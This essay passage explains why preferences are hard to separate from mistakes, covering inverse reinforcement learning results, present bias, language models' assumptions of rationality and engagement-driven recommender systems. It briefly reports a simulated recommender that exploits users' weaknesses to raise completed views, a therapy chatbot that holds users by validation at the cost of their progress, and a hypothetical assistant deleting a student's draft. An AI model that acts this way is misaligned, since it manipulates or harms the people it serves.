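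The class grows somewhat if it includes steps that keep a choice open. Maya is about to miss the deadline to register for her exam, and the fee is refundable. Someone who thinks she should rest and someone who thinks she should study can agree on reminding her, because a reminder takes her a few seconds and she can still withdraw. But keeping options open isn't good for everyone. Some of the Amsterdam office workers who asked for an apple might have been glad if the researchers had come back with only apples, and Parfit's nobleman went to a lawyer to close off an option.

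## Telling a preference from a mistake

Suppose Maya and the designers of her assistant agree that it should serve the wants she would have if she made no mistakes. The assistant must then work out which of her choices were mistakes. She studied on 6 evenings and watched videos on 24, and her mistakes may have been the evenings of videos, the evenings of studying, or some of each.

In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. He asked how it could find even a rough approximation of what that person wants, and thought nobody had an answer. A model of a person normally improves as its predictions improve, but a perfect forecast of Maya's evenings includes her mistakes, and an assistant that acts on the forecast will repeat them. To do better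 than Maya, it would have to know which parts of her behaviour are errors.

### Any behaviour fits any set of wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is the process, including its biases, that turns the reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward function from it. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows the whole policy, so it can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing from watching further.

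Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is one line long. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy is compatible with every reward function. For example, someone could claim that Maya cares only about playing the accordion, an instrument she has never touched. Observing more of her evenings could not disprove this if they also claimed that her planner turns a love of the accordion into videos and nursing textbooks.

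Asking Maya doesn't get around the theorem, because a full policy includes her answer to any question. If she says she regrets Tuesday's videos, that is another action, and the accordion planner produces it too. Most people would take her word for it, which is sensible but assumes that her regrets are a better guide to what she wants than how she spends her evenings.

The ordinary kinds of ambiguity were either harmless or went away once the observer saw Maya choose in new situations. This kind remains even after the observer has seen her choose in every situation.

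### Three absurd explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs of planner and reward function that anyone can construct from any policy. To apply them, suppose that Maya always studies when she gets home before six and always watches videos when she gets home later, and that she was early six times in the month of observation.

In one pair, Maya is perfectly rational. The reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In another, she has no preferences. Every reward is 0, and the planner produces her usual evening behavior whatever the rewards are. In the last, she always acts against her own preferences. The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

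All three explanations correctly predict all 30 evenings, but they imply very different actions for an assistant. If Maya is flawless, it should open the textbook on early evenings and a video on late ones. If she wants nothing, what the assistant does makes no difference. If she is perverse, it should do the opposite of what she does, opening a video on early evenings and the textbook on late ones.

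Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly an assistant could do if it knew nothing about the planner. They measure this by regret, the gap between the value a person gets and the most they could have got. Suppose that each evening the assistant opens either the textbook or a video, and Maya goes along with it. Rewards run from −1 to 1. If studying is worth 1 and videos −1, the regret from always opening videos is 2 an evening, the largest possible. If the values are reversed, the regret from always opening the textbook is the same.

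The assistant could hedge by opening the textbook with probability q. Its average loss per evening is then 2(1 − q) if she values studying and 2q if she values videos. These losses add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more, which is half the worst case. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, in general, for any way of acting there is some reward function under which the regret is at least half of the maximum. This worst-case result assumes that the assistant has no reason to think one reward function more likely than another, but people nearly always have such a reason.

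### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists have a similar problem with all data, because infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually keep the simplest, a practice known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that Occam's razor does not rule out the accordion.

Here the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function gives the policy, and the instruction to do so takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs adds only a few lines to that program, such as "give 1 if the action is the one the policy picks, otherwise 0". They are therefore about as short as a compatible explanation can be.

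A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include facts that aren't in the policy, such as how strong each of Maya's biases is and where it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so an account of what people really think the goods are worth needs separate corrections for chocolate and wine.

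Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture and give evidence that judgements of rationality vary. Joan Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

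Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of every reward in the most sensible account of Maya and have the planner minimise instead of maximise, the new account is almost exactly as short and makes the same predictions, but in it Maya wants the opposite of everything she seems to want. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would rule out the three absurd pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a Maya who is flawless on weekdays and wants nothing at weekends.

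Ruling these out requires a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a mistake or a true want. Nobody can currently get one by looking inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and matches her opponent Bob's bet. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence that he has her beaten. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether her code used the cards or Bob's manner, provided one knew what its variables stood for. Even a neuroscientist can't read Maya's brain this way, and an assistant with access to her calendar and email knows much less about her than a neuroscientist could.

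Almost everyone accepts that people mostly do what they want, and that assumption is enough to rule out the perverse Maya. Explanations that sensible people take seriously are harder to rule out.

### The same evenings with present bias

Present bias is one of these. Suppose that an evening of study takes Maya 4 units of effort tonight and brings a benefit of B units months later, when she has the certificate. She multiplies later benefits by a weight b, which is 1 if she counts them in full and 0.5 if she counts them at half. With reliability k set to 1, the value of studying over watching videos that night is bB − 4. Based on her choices over 30 evenings, this value is −1.39, so bB is 2.61.

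If b is 1, then B is 2.61, so an evening's study is a net loss of 1.39 and she is right to watch videos. If b is 0.5, then B is 5.23 and studying is a net gain of 1.23, which she forgoes four nights out of five because the effort is immediate and the benefit comes later. Her choices determine only the product of b and B, much as they determined only the product of k and D in the noisy-rational model. That ambiguity was harmless there because every version ranked videos first, but here whether she should study depends on which version is true.

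Choices made in advance can distinguish the two explanations. On Sunday, the effort and benefit of Wednesday's study are both in the future, so b applies to both, and the value of studying is b(B − 4). With b at 1 this is still −1.39, and she would choose to study 20 per cent of the time. With b at 0.5 it is 0.61, and she would do so 65 per cent of the time. If Maya could fix ten evenings in advance and chose study for six of them, the odds would shift towards present bias by a factor of about 43.

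But a third version fits all of these choices. In it, Maya has no present bias and B is 2.61, but on Sundays, when she is rested, she expects the effort of an evening's study to be 2 rather than 4. The value of studying then looks like 2.61 − 2, which is 0.61 again.

| Version of Maya | Benefit B | True net value of an evening's study | Studies, choosing on the night | Studies, choosing on Sunday |
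|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 2.61 | −1.39 | 20% | 20% |
| Present bias, b = 0.5 | 5.23 | +1.23 | 20% | 65% |
| No present bias, underestimates the effort on Sundays | 2.61 | −1.39 | 20% | 65% |

Present-biased Maya and the Maya who misjudges the effort make the same choices, but the first makes her mistakes in the evening and the second makes hers on Sunday. An assistant could ask Maya on Sunday how tiring she expects the work to be, then compare her answer with how she feels on Wednesday. That would help tell the two cases apart if she reports both accurately.

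Even if Maya certainly has present bias, someone must decide whether her plans or her actions should count as what she wants. Economists usually side with her plans and calculate welfare with b set to 1. One reason is that she wants to study on a given Wednesday on every day before it, and changes her mind only that night. On the other hand, she has to do the work on Wednesday, and it is easy to make ambitious plans on Sunday for work she won't have to do until later. Observing more of her plans and actions could not show which should count.

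The conclusion also depends on how strong the bias is. With a cost of 4, studying is worthwhile only if b is below 0.65. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) estimated b at about 0.9 for effort by having students decide how to spread tedious tasks over several weeks. At 0.9, B is 2.90 and studying is a net loss of 1.10, so an assistant that assumed an ordinary amount of present bias would still tell Maya to drop the course. But the assistant can't tell from the evenings that the cost is 4. If it were 20, studying would be worthwhile for any b below 0.93.

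### Estimating biases and preferences together

Researchers have tried to estimate biases and preferences at the same time, by assuming a few plausible kinds of planner and inferring which best fits the data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for simulated people walking to lunch through a small grid of streets. Some of these walkers have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. Others have present bias, which can be naive or sophisticated. A naive walker sets out for the vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated walker foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

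The method starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs, degrees of bias and levels of random error, and weights each combination by how likely it would make the observed walks. In one test, a walker ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the cafe trip as a random error. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, because the cafe trip followed the detour that a sophisticated walker would take to avoid temptation.

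Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the cafe. This is weak evidence for the model, though they cite it as support. They report a margin of error of 7 points, but the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives about 14 points for 50 people answering once, so opinion may have been evenly split. Other experiments in the paper are more informative. When 120 people learned that a walker had gone to the cafe on earlier days, they rated temptation the best explanation for his ending up with a doughnut. People who knew nothing about the walker's past more often suggested that he had false beliefs or simply liked that shop. Both people's explanations and the model's depend on prior beliefs about the walker.

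This method works because its designers decided in advance which biases a walker could have. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of this with a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A model that accounts only for present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

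Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how agents plan. They simulated agents on small grids in which seven squares carried rewards. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or present-biased, and each kind also had a version that made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning, then worked backwards through it to infer the rewards. They scored the inferred rewards by how much of the available reward one could collect by relying on them.

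The theorem rules out telling preferences from mistakes without assumptions, so the researchers tried two. In one version, they told the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples, so that it could learn the biases there and apply them to the rest. This recovered 89.5 per cent of the available reward on average. In the other, the network began as an imitation of a perfect planner and adjusted from there, which recovered about 86 per cent. Treating every agent as a perfect planner recovered 67 per cent, and treating every agent as noisily rational recovered 80 per cent.

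When Shah and colleagues then removed the assumption that agents plan almost perfectly, the share fell to 2.6 per cent. Yet this version predicted the agents' moves better than any other when the researchers rearranged the walls. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72 per cent of moves, against 64 per cent for the version that kept the assumption. The network that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, which is the problem Christiano worried about. The experiment used only simulated agents, but the failure comes from the theorem, and there is no reason to expect real people's preferences to be easier to infer.

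An assistant could use the version with known rewards. If Maya books a train, the assistant can assume that she wants to catch it. If she misses three trains out of ten by leaving late, it learns that she underestimates how long things take, and it could then correct her study plans in the same way. This also assumes that Maya plans her studying the way she plans her journeys. Shah and colleagues call that kind of assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

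Economists have extended Samuelson's consistency test to ask whether any present-biased consumer could have made the observed purchases. This is difficult because present-biased people make plans and abandon them, while purchases show only what they did in the end, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid explain in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023). In 2021, Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford had proposed testing whether spending satisfies equations that hold for a present-biased consumer who foresees their own lapses. Echenique and Tserenjigmid proved that some spending satisfies the equations even though no such consumer would choose it. When prices fall over time, and fall faster at first, every pattern of spending passes the test, so passing gives no evidence of present bias.

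Echenique and Tserenjigmid derived tests that do work, both for consumers who foresee their lapses and for those who don't. But these tests need several observations of the same person choosing from different sets of options, which are easier to get in a laboratory than in a household survey. An assistant has an advantage over the economists because it may see the person's plan. If Maya uses her calendar on Sunday to schedule "study, 8 pm" for Wednesday, then opens a video app at that time, both are on record. A calendar entry is free, though, and economists put more trust in costly steps, such as paying for software that blocks the video site. But the grocery experiments suggest that the people who most need such software may be the least likely to buy it.

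### The cost of a wrong model

No one will ever have an exact model of how Maya makes mistakes, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong preferences or badly wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that both can happen. They proved that for any set of observed choices, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model expects but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. The proof relies on the person's odd behaviour occurring at exactly the actions in the data, which would be very unlikely in real life.

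Their second result is more encouraging. It requires, for example, that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla ice cream, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to prefer vanilla. Under a stronger mathematical version of this condition, the average squared error in the inferred rewards is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model lowers the maximum possible error. In simple simulated tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, including data from human players, they found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the rewards.

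But researchers can't tell from Maya's evenings whether a model's error is small. Hong and colleagues measure the error by how differently the model and the person would behave given the same true reward function. Suppose B is really 5.23 and b is 0.5. A model without present bias, given the true value of B, predicts that she studies on 77 per cent of evenings, but she studies on 20 per cent. That is a large error, so the guarantee permits a large error in the inferred rewards. Researchers who fit the model to her evenings wouldn't notice, because they don't know B. They would set it to 2.61, and the model would fit perfectly.

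Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and for measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. If one reward function values studying 0.01 more than videos and another values it 0.01 less, the two are numerically very close but lead to opposite recommendations. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order. Using this distance, they conclude that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred rewards.

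Maya's case supports them. If her true b is 0.6, studying is a net gain of 0.36, but a researcher who assumes 0.7 will calculate a net loss of 0.27 and advise her to stop. In a more extreme case, from experiments by Shah and colleagues, an exact formula for a perfect planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward when the agent did plan perfectly, but 9 per cent when the agent was equally sensible but made random errors. Observers can also be wrong about the options a person had. If Maya left her textbook at work on four of the evenings, those evenings aren't evidence that she preferred videos.

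A known bias, however, can make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole regardless of what lies on either side. An optimist takes the risk to reach the larger reward, which reveals where that reward is.

An estimate of someone's biases is also useful to anyone who wants to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that picks one video a day for each of 150 users from 1,000 candidates. Users were more likely to finish a video if it matched their preferences or if its tricks, such as cliffhangers, matched their weaknesses. A system that knew both and aimed only for completed views got users to finish 77 per cent of videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, at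 about −2.4 on the simulation's scale. A system that chose the video each user would most enjoy got them to finish 46 per cent and left them at about +3. The size of the gap depends on the formulas Gorman and Armstrong chose, but the simulation shows that separating preferences from mistakes doesn't ensure that a company will serve the preferences.

### Whether language models already share our assumptions

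People tell preferences from mistakes all the time. If a friend walks to a restaurant that turns out to be closed, we assume she thought it was open. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions, since the theorem applies to human observers too. Gorman and Armstrong add that many of these assumptions seem too obvious to state, for example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not having a good time. They think writing out the full list by hand would take far too much work.

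Language models may offer a way round this. People have written an enormous amount about regret, temptation, bad decisions and what their friends really want, and a model trained on that text may have absorbed the necessary assumptions without anyone listing them. If so, an assistant could judge Maya's evenings much as a thoughtful friend would. This is the best hope of a practical answer to the theorem, because people's writing can supply the assumptions that observation alone can't.

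In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict a large set of choices people had made between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Those choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what the humans had chosen.

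In a second experiment, the models judged how strongly a person's choice among sets of sweets showed that they liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices had a 0.97 correlation with people's ranking. Psychologists had already found that people treat one another as almost perfectly rational in this task. So the models had absorbed a shared human assumption that other people choose sensibly, but the gambles show that they often don't. An assistant that interpreted Maya this way would infer from 24 evenings of videos that she likes videos better.

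These results have limits. Liu and colleagues ran the sweets experiment in April and May 2024, on models that companies have since replaced several times. Gambles for small sums leave little room for temptation or regret, which most people would think of in Maya's case. It also isn't clear that picking the option with the lower average payoff is a mistake, since a person may reasonably prefer a certain $5 to an even chance of $11. The study shows that the models predicted people's choices badly, but not that they misjudged which choices were errors.

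Later studies have mostly examined models' own choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a large set of experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions of preference, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. On questions of belief, such as estimating probabilities, the advanced models often gave rational answers. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that, in a gambling task, some models were more averse to risk than people were, while others sought it out. A model's own taste for risk is a poor basis for guessing Maya's, but these findings suggest that Liu and colleagues' results may not hold for current models.

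*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to propose what a person walking towards a restaurant might want, and to estimate how likely each step would be if they wanted it. An explicit calculation combines these estimates, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement alone. The design suits an assistant because anyone can inspect the links it assumes between wants and actions. The tests vary which restaurants are open and where the person goes, so they cover the person's circumstances better than their mistakes.

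*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences and errors together from their answers to direct questions, then uses the estimates to predict their moves in the last round of several games. In every game, every model earned more for itself than its answers had implied. The inferred preferences didn't carry over from the questions to the games, even though researchers can ask a model far more questions than Maya will answer.

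None of these studies tests whether a model can identify which past choices people themselves regard as mistakes. Such a test is feasible, and a model would probably do well on much of it, because people agree about errors that come from false beliefs. If Maya misses the registration deadline because she had the wrong date, almost anyone would call that a mistake. People agree much less when someone's plans conflict with her actions, as the nearly even split over the doughnuts suggests. A model trained on human text would have learned both the view that Maya is letting herself down on her 24 evenings and the view that she has earned a rest. It might well give the more common view, which she may not share.

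## Learning from clicks, viewing time and purchases

Companies were inferring what people wanted from their behaviour on a huge scale long before they sold AI assistants. They used recommender systems, programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show each person. Online shops have run them since the 1990s, and Instagram and Twitter both replaced newest-first feeds with them in 2016. A recommender system has far more data than 30 evenings of one person's life, and its owner can test a change on millions of users. An assistant that relies on behaviour alone is unlikely to have better conditions for learning what its user wants.

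### How a log becomes a ranking

A platform records each person's engagement with the items it shows them, meaning actions such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing, buying, or staying to watch. The company trains a model on this log to predict how likely a person is to take each action on an item they haven't seen yet. The core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of these predictions, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop of academics and people from seven large platforms. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the items with the highest totals at the top.

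In an invented example, a video platform gives a weight of 1 to the chance of a click, 0.2 to each minute of expected viewing, and 10 to the chance that the person shares the video. When Maya opens the app, the platform chooses between two videos for the top of her screen.

| Video | Chance of a click | Expected minutes | Chance of sharing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama episode with a cliffhanger | 0.40 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.4 + 2.4 + 0.2 = 3.0 |
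| Lecture on drug dosages | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5 |

The drama scores much higher. Now suppose the platform also predicts whether Maya would say, if asked, that a video was worth her time, and puts the chance at 0.3 for the drama and 0.9 for the lecture. If this prediction gets a weight of 4, the drama still leads by 4.2 to 4.1, but with a weight of 5, the lecture leads by 5.0 to 4.5. Maya's behaviour can improve the predictions, but somebody at the company has to choose the weight.

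Companies mostly want the ranking weights that improve retention, meaning that people keep coming back over the long run. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to find these weights. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and estimates from ordinary logs mix up the effect of the ranking with differences between users. The workshop's participants did agree, as a rule of thumb, that actions requiring more effort tend to matter more for retention, such as a long comment compared with a short one, or a bookmark compared with a glance. In 2012, YouTube changed its target from clicks alone to a mixture of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term.

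A purchase is stronger evidence of what someone wants than a click, because the buyer gives up money for it. If Maya spends $60 on a pharmacology textbook, an assistant should probably give that more weight than dozens of idle clicks. But the purchase shows only what she wanted when she paid, and the shop's records look the same whether she reads the book or never opens it.

### When more viewing means less benefit

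Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask whether a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off would succeed if it could observe only their behaviour. This sets aside the common complaint that platforms pursue engagement for advertising money.

In their model, each user has an impulsive part and a deliberate part. After each video there is a probability p that the impulsive part is hooked, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate part decides whether to stay. It gets a value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every video also uses up time that the user could have spent on something else, and we can set the value of that time at 1 per video. On average the user wants 1/(1 − q) videos. Once they have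 had enough, the impulsive part carries them through another p/(1 − p), which are worth nothing to them and still use up time. So, on average,

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) adds to viewing and subtracts from benefit, which is the source of the trouble.

Suppose Maya watches an average of 5 videos an evening. Each video she enjoys is worth 3 to her, and each video she watches takes time worth 1, so her average benefit is 15 − 5 = 10. The platform then changes what it shows her, and her average rises to 6 videos. If the new videos hold her interest for longer, she might enjoy all 6, and her benefit would rise to 12. If they end on more cliffhangers, she might still enjoy only 5 on average and keep watching on impulse, and her benefit would fall to 9. The platform's log shows an average of 6 videos in both cases, so the platform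 can't use that number to tell whether she is better off.

A platform that took the rise as a good sign would continue in the same direction. If it is adding cliffhangers, Maya is watching 14 videos by the time p reaches 0.9, and her benefit has fallen to 1. At 15 videos, her benefit reaches zero. Her deliberate part, which decides whether to open the app, then stops opening it, and her viewing drops to none. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever only p changes, the selection that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. They think this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

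More pull can be good for the user, because gripping videos are often more enjoyable. If v is 3 + p, Maya's benefit rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, at which point she watches about 6 videos. Beyond that, the benefit falls, reaching zero at about 20 videos. So even for one person on one app, more viewing can accompany either a higher or a lower benefit.

Viewing time can also mislead when no item is tempting. A ten-part series on drug dosages might keep Maya watching for longer than one good lecture on the same material, with each part worth less to her. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that maximising viewing time goes wrong only when it favours items that have a stronger pull or that hold interest longer but are worth less. If no item has much pull and all are worth about the same, the selection that maximises viewing time is close to the best one for the user.

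A platform needs something other than viewing time to tell which case it is in. It can ask people after a session how they feel about the time they spent, and check whether they rate long sessions higher than short ones. It can count visitors as well as minutes, since a change that lengthens sessions but drives some people away probably relies on pull. It can also insert a pause, which gives the deliberate part of the user a chance to decide. If Maya watches six videos because she wants six, a pause will make little difference, but if cliffhangers keep her watching, she will often leave. This inference depends on the designer being right about what a pause does, which can't be confirmed from the log.

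The model also assumes that the user's real wants are those of the deliberate part, as economists usually do when they study present bias. Even under that assumption, the log doesn't show what the deliberate part wants. This problem isn't limited to platforms. Kleinberg and colleagues note that an independent browser add-on that reordered a feed using the person's activity would also have to rely on engagement. An assistant that has read Maya's laptop history is in much the same position.

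### Teaching the algorithm

Perhaps Maya could correct the algorithm herself by refusing what she doesn't want to see more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculated how far ahead a user would have to think for this to be worthwhile.

In this model, the deliberate part of the user decides whether to start an item and the impulsive part decides how long to continue. There are two kinds of item, and everybody spends longer on the more tempting kind, but some users get more out of the other. The algorithm is designed to maximise total viewing. It estimates which kind of user it is serving and revises that estimate each time the user starts or declines an item. When enough other users are happy with the tempting items, it shows those by default.

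Say that a drama is worth 9 to Maya and a lecture 10. If she watches the drama she gets 9, and the app continues to offer dramas. If she refuses it she gets nothing this time, but the app switches to lectures and she gets 10 from each one after that. Over the next N suggestions, watching brings 9N and refusing brings 10(N − 1), so refusing is better only if N is more than 10. In general, she has to look further ahead than

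value of the lecture / (value of the lecture − value of the drama)

which is 10/(10 − 9) here. Shirali derives this threshold for users who care a little less about each later suggestion than about the one before, with N as a measure of how quickly that concern fades. If the drama were worth only 5, the threshold would be 2. The algorithm is therefore hardest to correct when the temptation is nearly as good as what the user really wants. A person who doesn't look far enough ahead will watch every drama, and the algorithm will go on offering them.

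Now suppose Maya has a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it takes 0.5 in effort. If people stay with a drama for twice as long as with a lecture, she can press the button and still start nearly half of the dramas without leading the algorithm to favour them. Her first round is then worth about half of 9, minus 0.5, or 4, whereas refusing outright was worth nothing. Using the button beats simply watching when 4 + 10(N − 1) is more than 9N, so N has to be more than 6, down from 10. The button helps because Maya no longer has to give up a whole evening's drama to show her preference, and the threshold would be lower still if the button were easier to press.

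The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them. Maya may not, given how badly people forecast their own feelings. Her wants also differ from one session to the next. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but would happily listen to a favourite, distracting singer in the evening. Refusing the singer during work would mislead the algorithm about what to play after dinner. Another example is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. To get better help later, its users would have to turn down comfort when they are probably least inclined to plan.

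Real platforms have had such buttons for years, but most of the platforms at the workshop reported that only a few per cent of users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. One had raised participation by as much as ten times by making a control easier to find. The rare clicks are still informative. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. When it trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used the model in ranking, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 per cent and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent. The model predicts dislikes for everyone, so the feed would also have changed for people who never clicked the X.

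### What people say they want to see

One way to test whether engagement matches people's stated preferences is to ask them about their own feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for Twitter, whose algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a person would linger on a tweet for two minutes. In February 2023, they recruited 806 regular users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

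People rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the newest-first list. This means that a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated above a random tweet from the list roughly 52 times in 100. For political tweets, the algorithm did worse than the list by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 45 times in 100. Twitter has kept some users on a newest-first feed since 2016 for comparison, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper that found these users saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. The algorithm therefore increased use substantially but barely increased how much people said they wanted the tweets.

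Anger may explain part of the gap. The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the newest ones, and they made readers angrier too. An angry reply is engagement, so it helps a tweet rank higher even when the person replying would rather not have seen the tweet.

The study has limitations. The participants were crowd workers, younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one at a time in a survey, not while scrolling. The newest-first list also reflects the algorithm as well as deliberate choice, because people often follow accounts the algorithm has shown them. That would make the two lists more alike and could hide part of the difference.

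### How much use people would not have chosen

Milli and colleagues measured what people think of individual tweets, whereas Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured how much time people spend on apps and asked how much of it they would have chosen in advance. In 2020, the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting a daily limit on any app. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, so in most cases people couldn't lift it when tempted.

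The tool was optional, but 78 per cent of the people who had it set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group with the tool used the six apps for 22 minutes (16 per cent) less per day than the others. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who expected to stick to their plans anyway would have little reason to give up money for it.

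Allcott and colleagues also paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and by 12 in the three weeks after that, so using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less. The researchers combined both results in a model in which overuse strengthens the habit over time. They estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, or 31 per cent.

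The experiment supports a little under half of the 31 per cent, and the rest depends on how the model extends the habit effect into the long run. Several choices probably make the figure too low, such as the assumption that the limits removed self-control problems entirely. But the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. They also define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance, so the figure measures the gap between what people planned and what they did. That gap counts as a mistake only if one thinks people's plans should take priority over their later choices.

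An average is also a poor guide to any one person. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. An assistant that cut everyone's viewing by a third would annoy the first group and barely help the second. Short videos have become far more popular since 2020, according to the brief, so the figures may be out of date.

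### The case for engagement data

The same brief gives a good reason not to dismiss engagement. It estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of what people gain from social media, beyond anything they pay, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year for a single platform. If those are anywhere near right, most of the time people spend on these apps is worth something to them, and a log of that time contains information about what they like.

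Engagement data is also plentiful. Everyone who uses a platform produces it, including the great majority who would never answer a survey, and Kleinberg and colleagues say there is orders of magnitude more of it than survey data. It is fairly hard to fake. Maya needs only two seconds to claim on a survey that she loves lectures, but she would have to sit through them to give the same impression through her viewing. Other people can exploit the signal, though. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running many of its most popular American pages for Christian, Black and Native American audiences. They mainly reposted copied material that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

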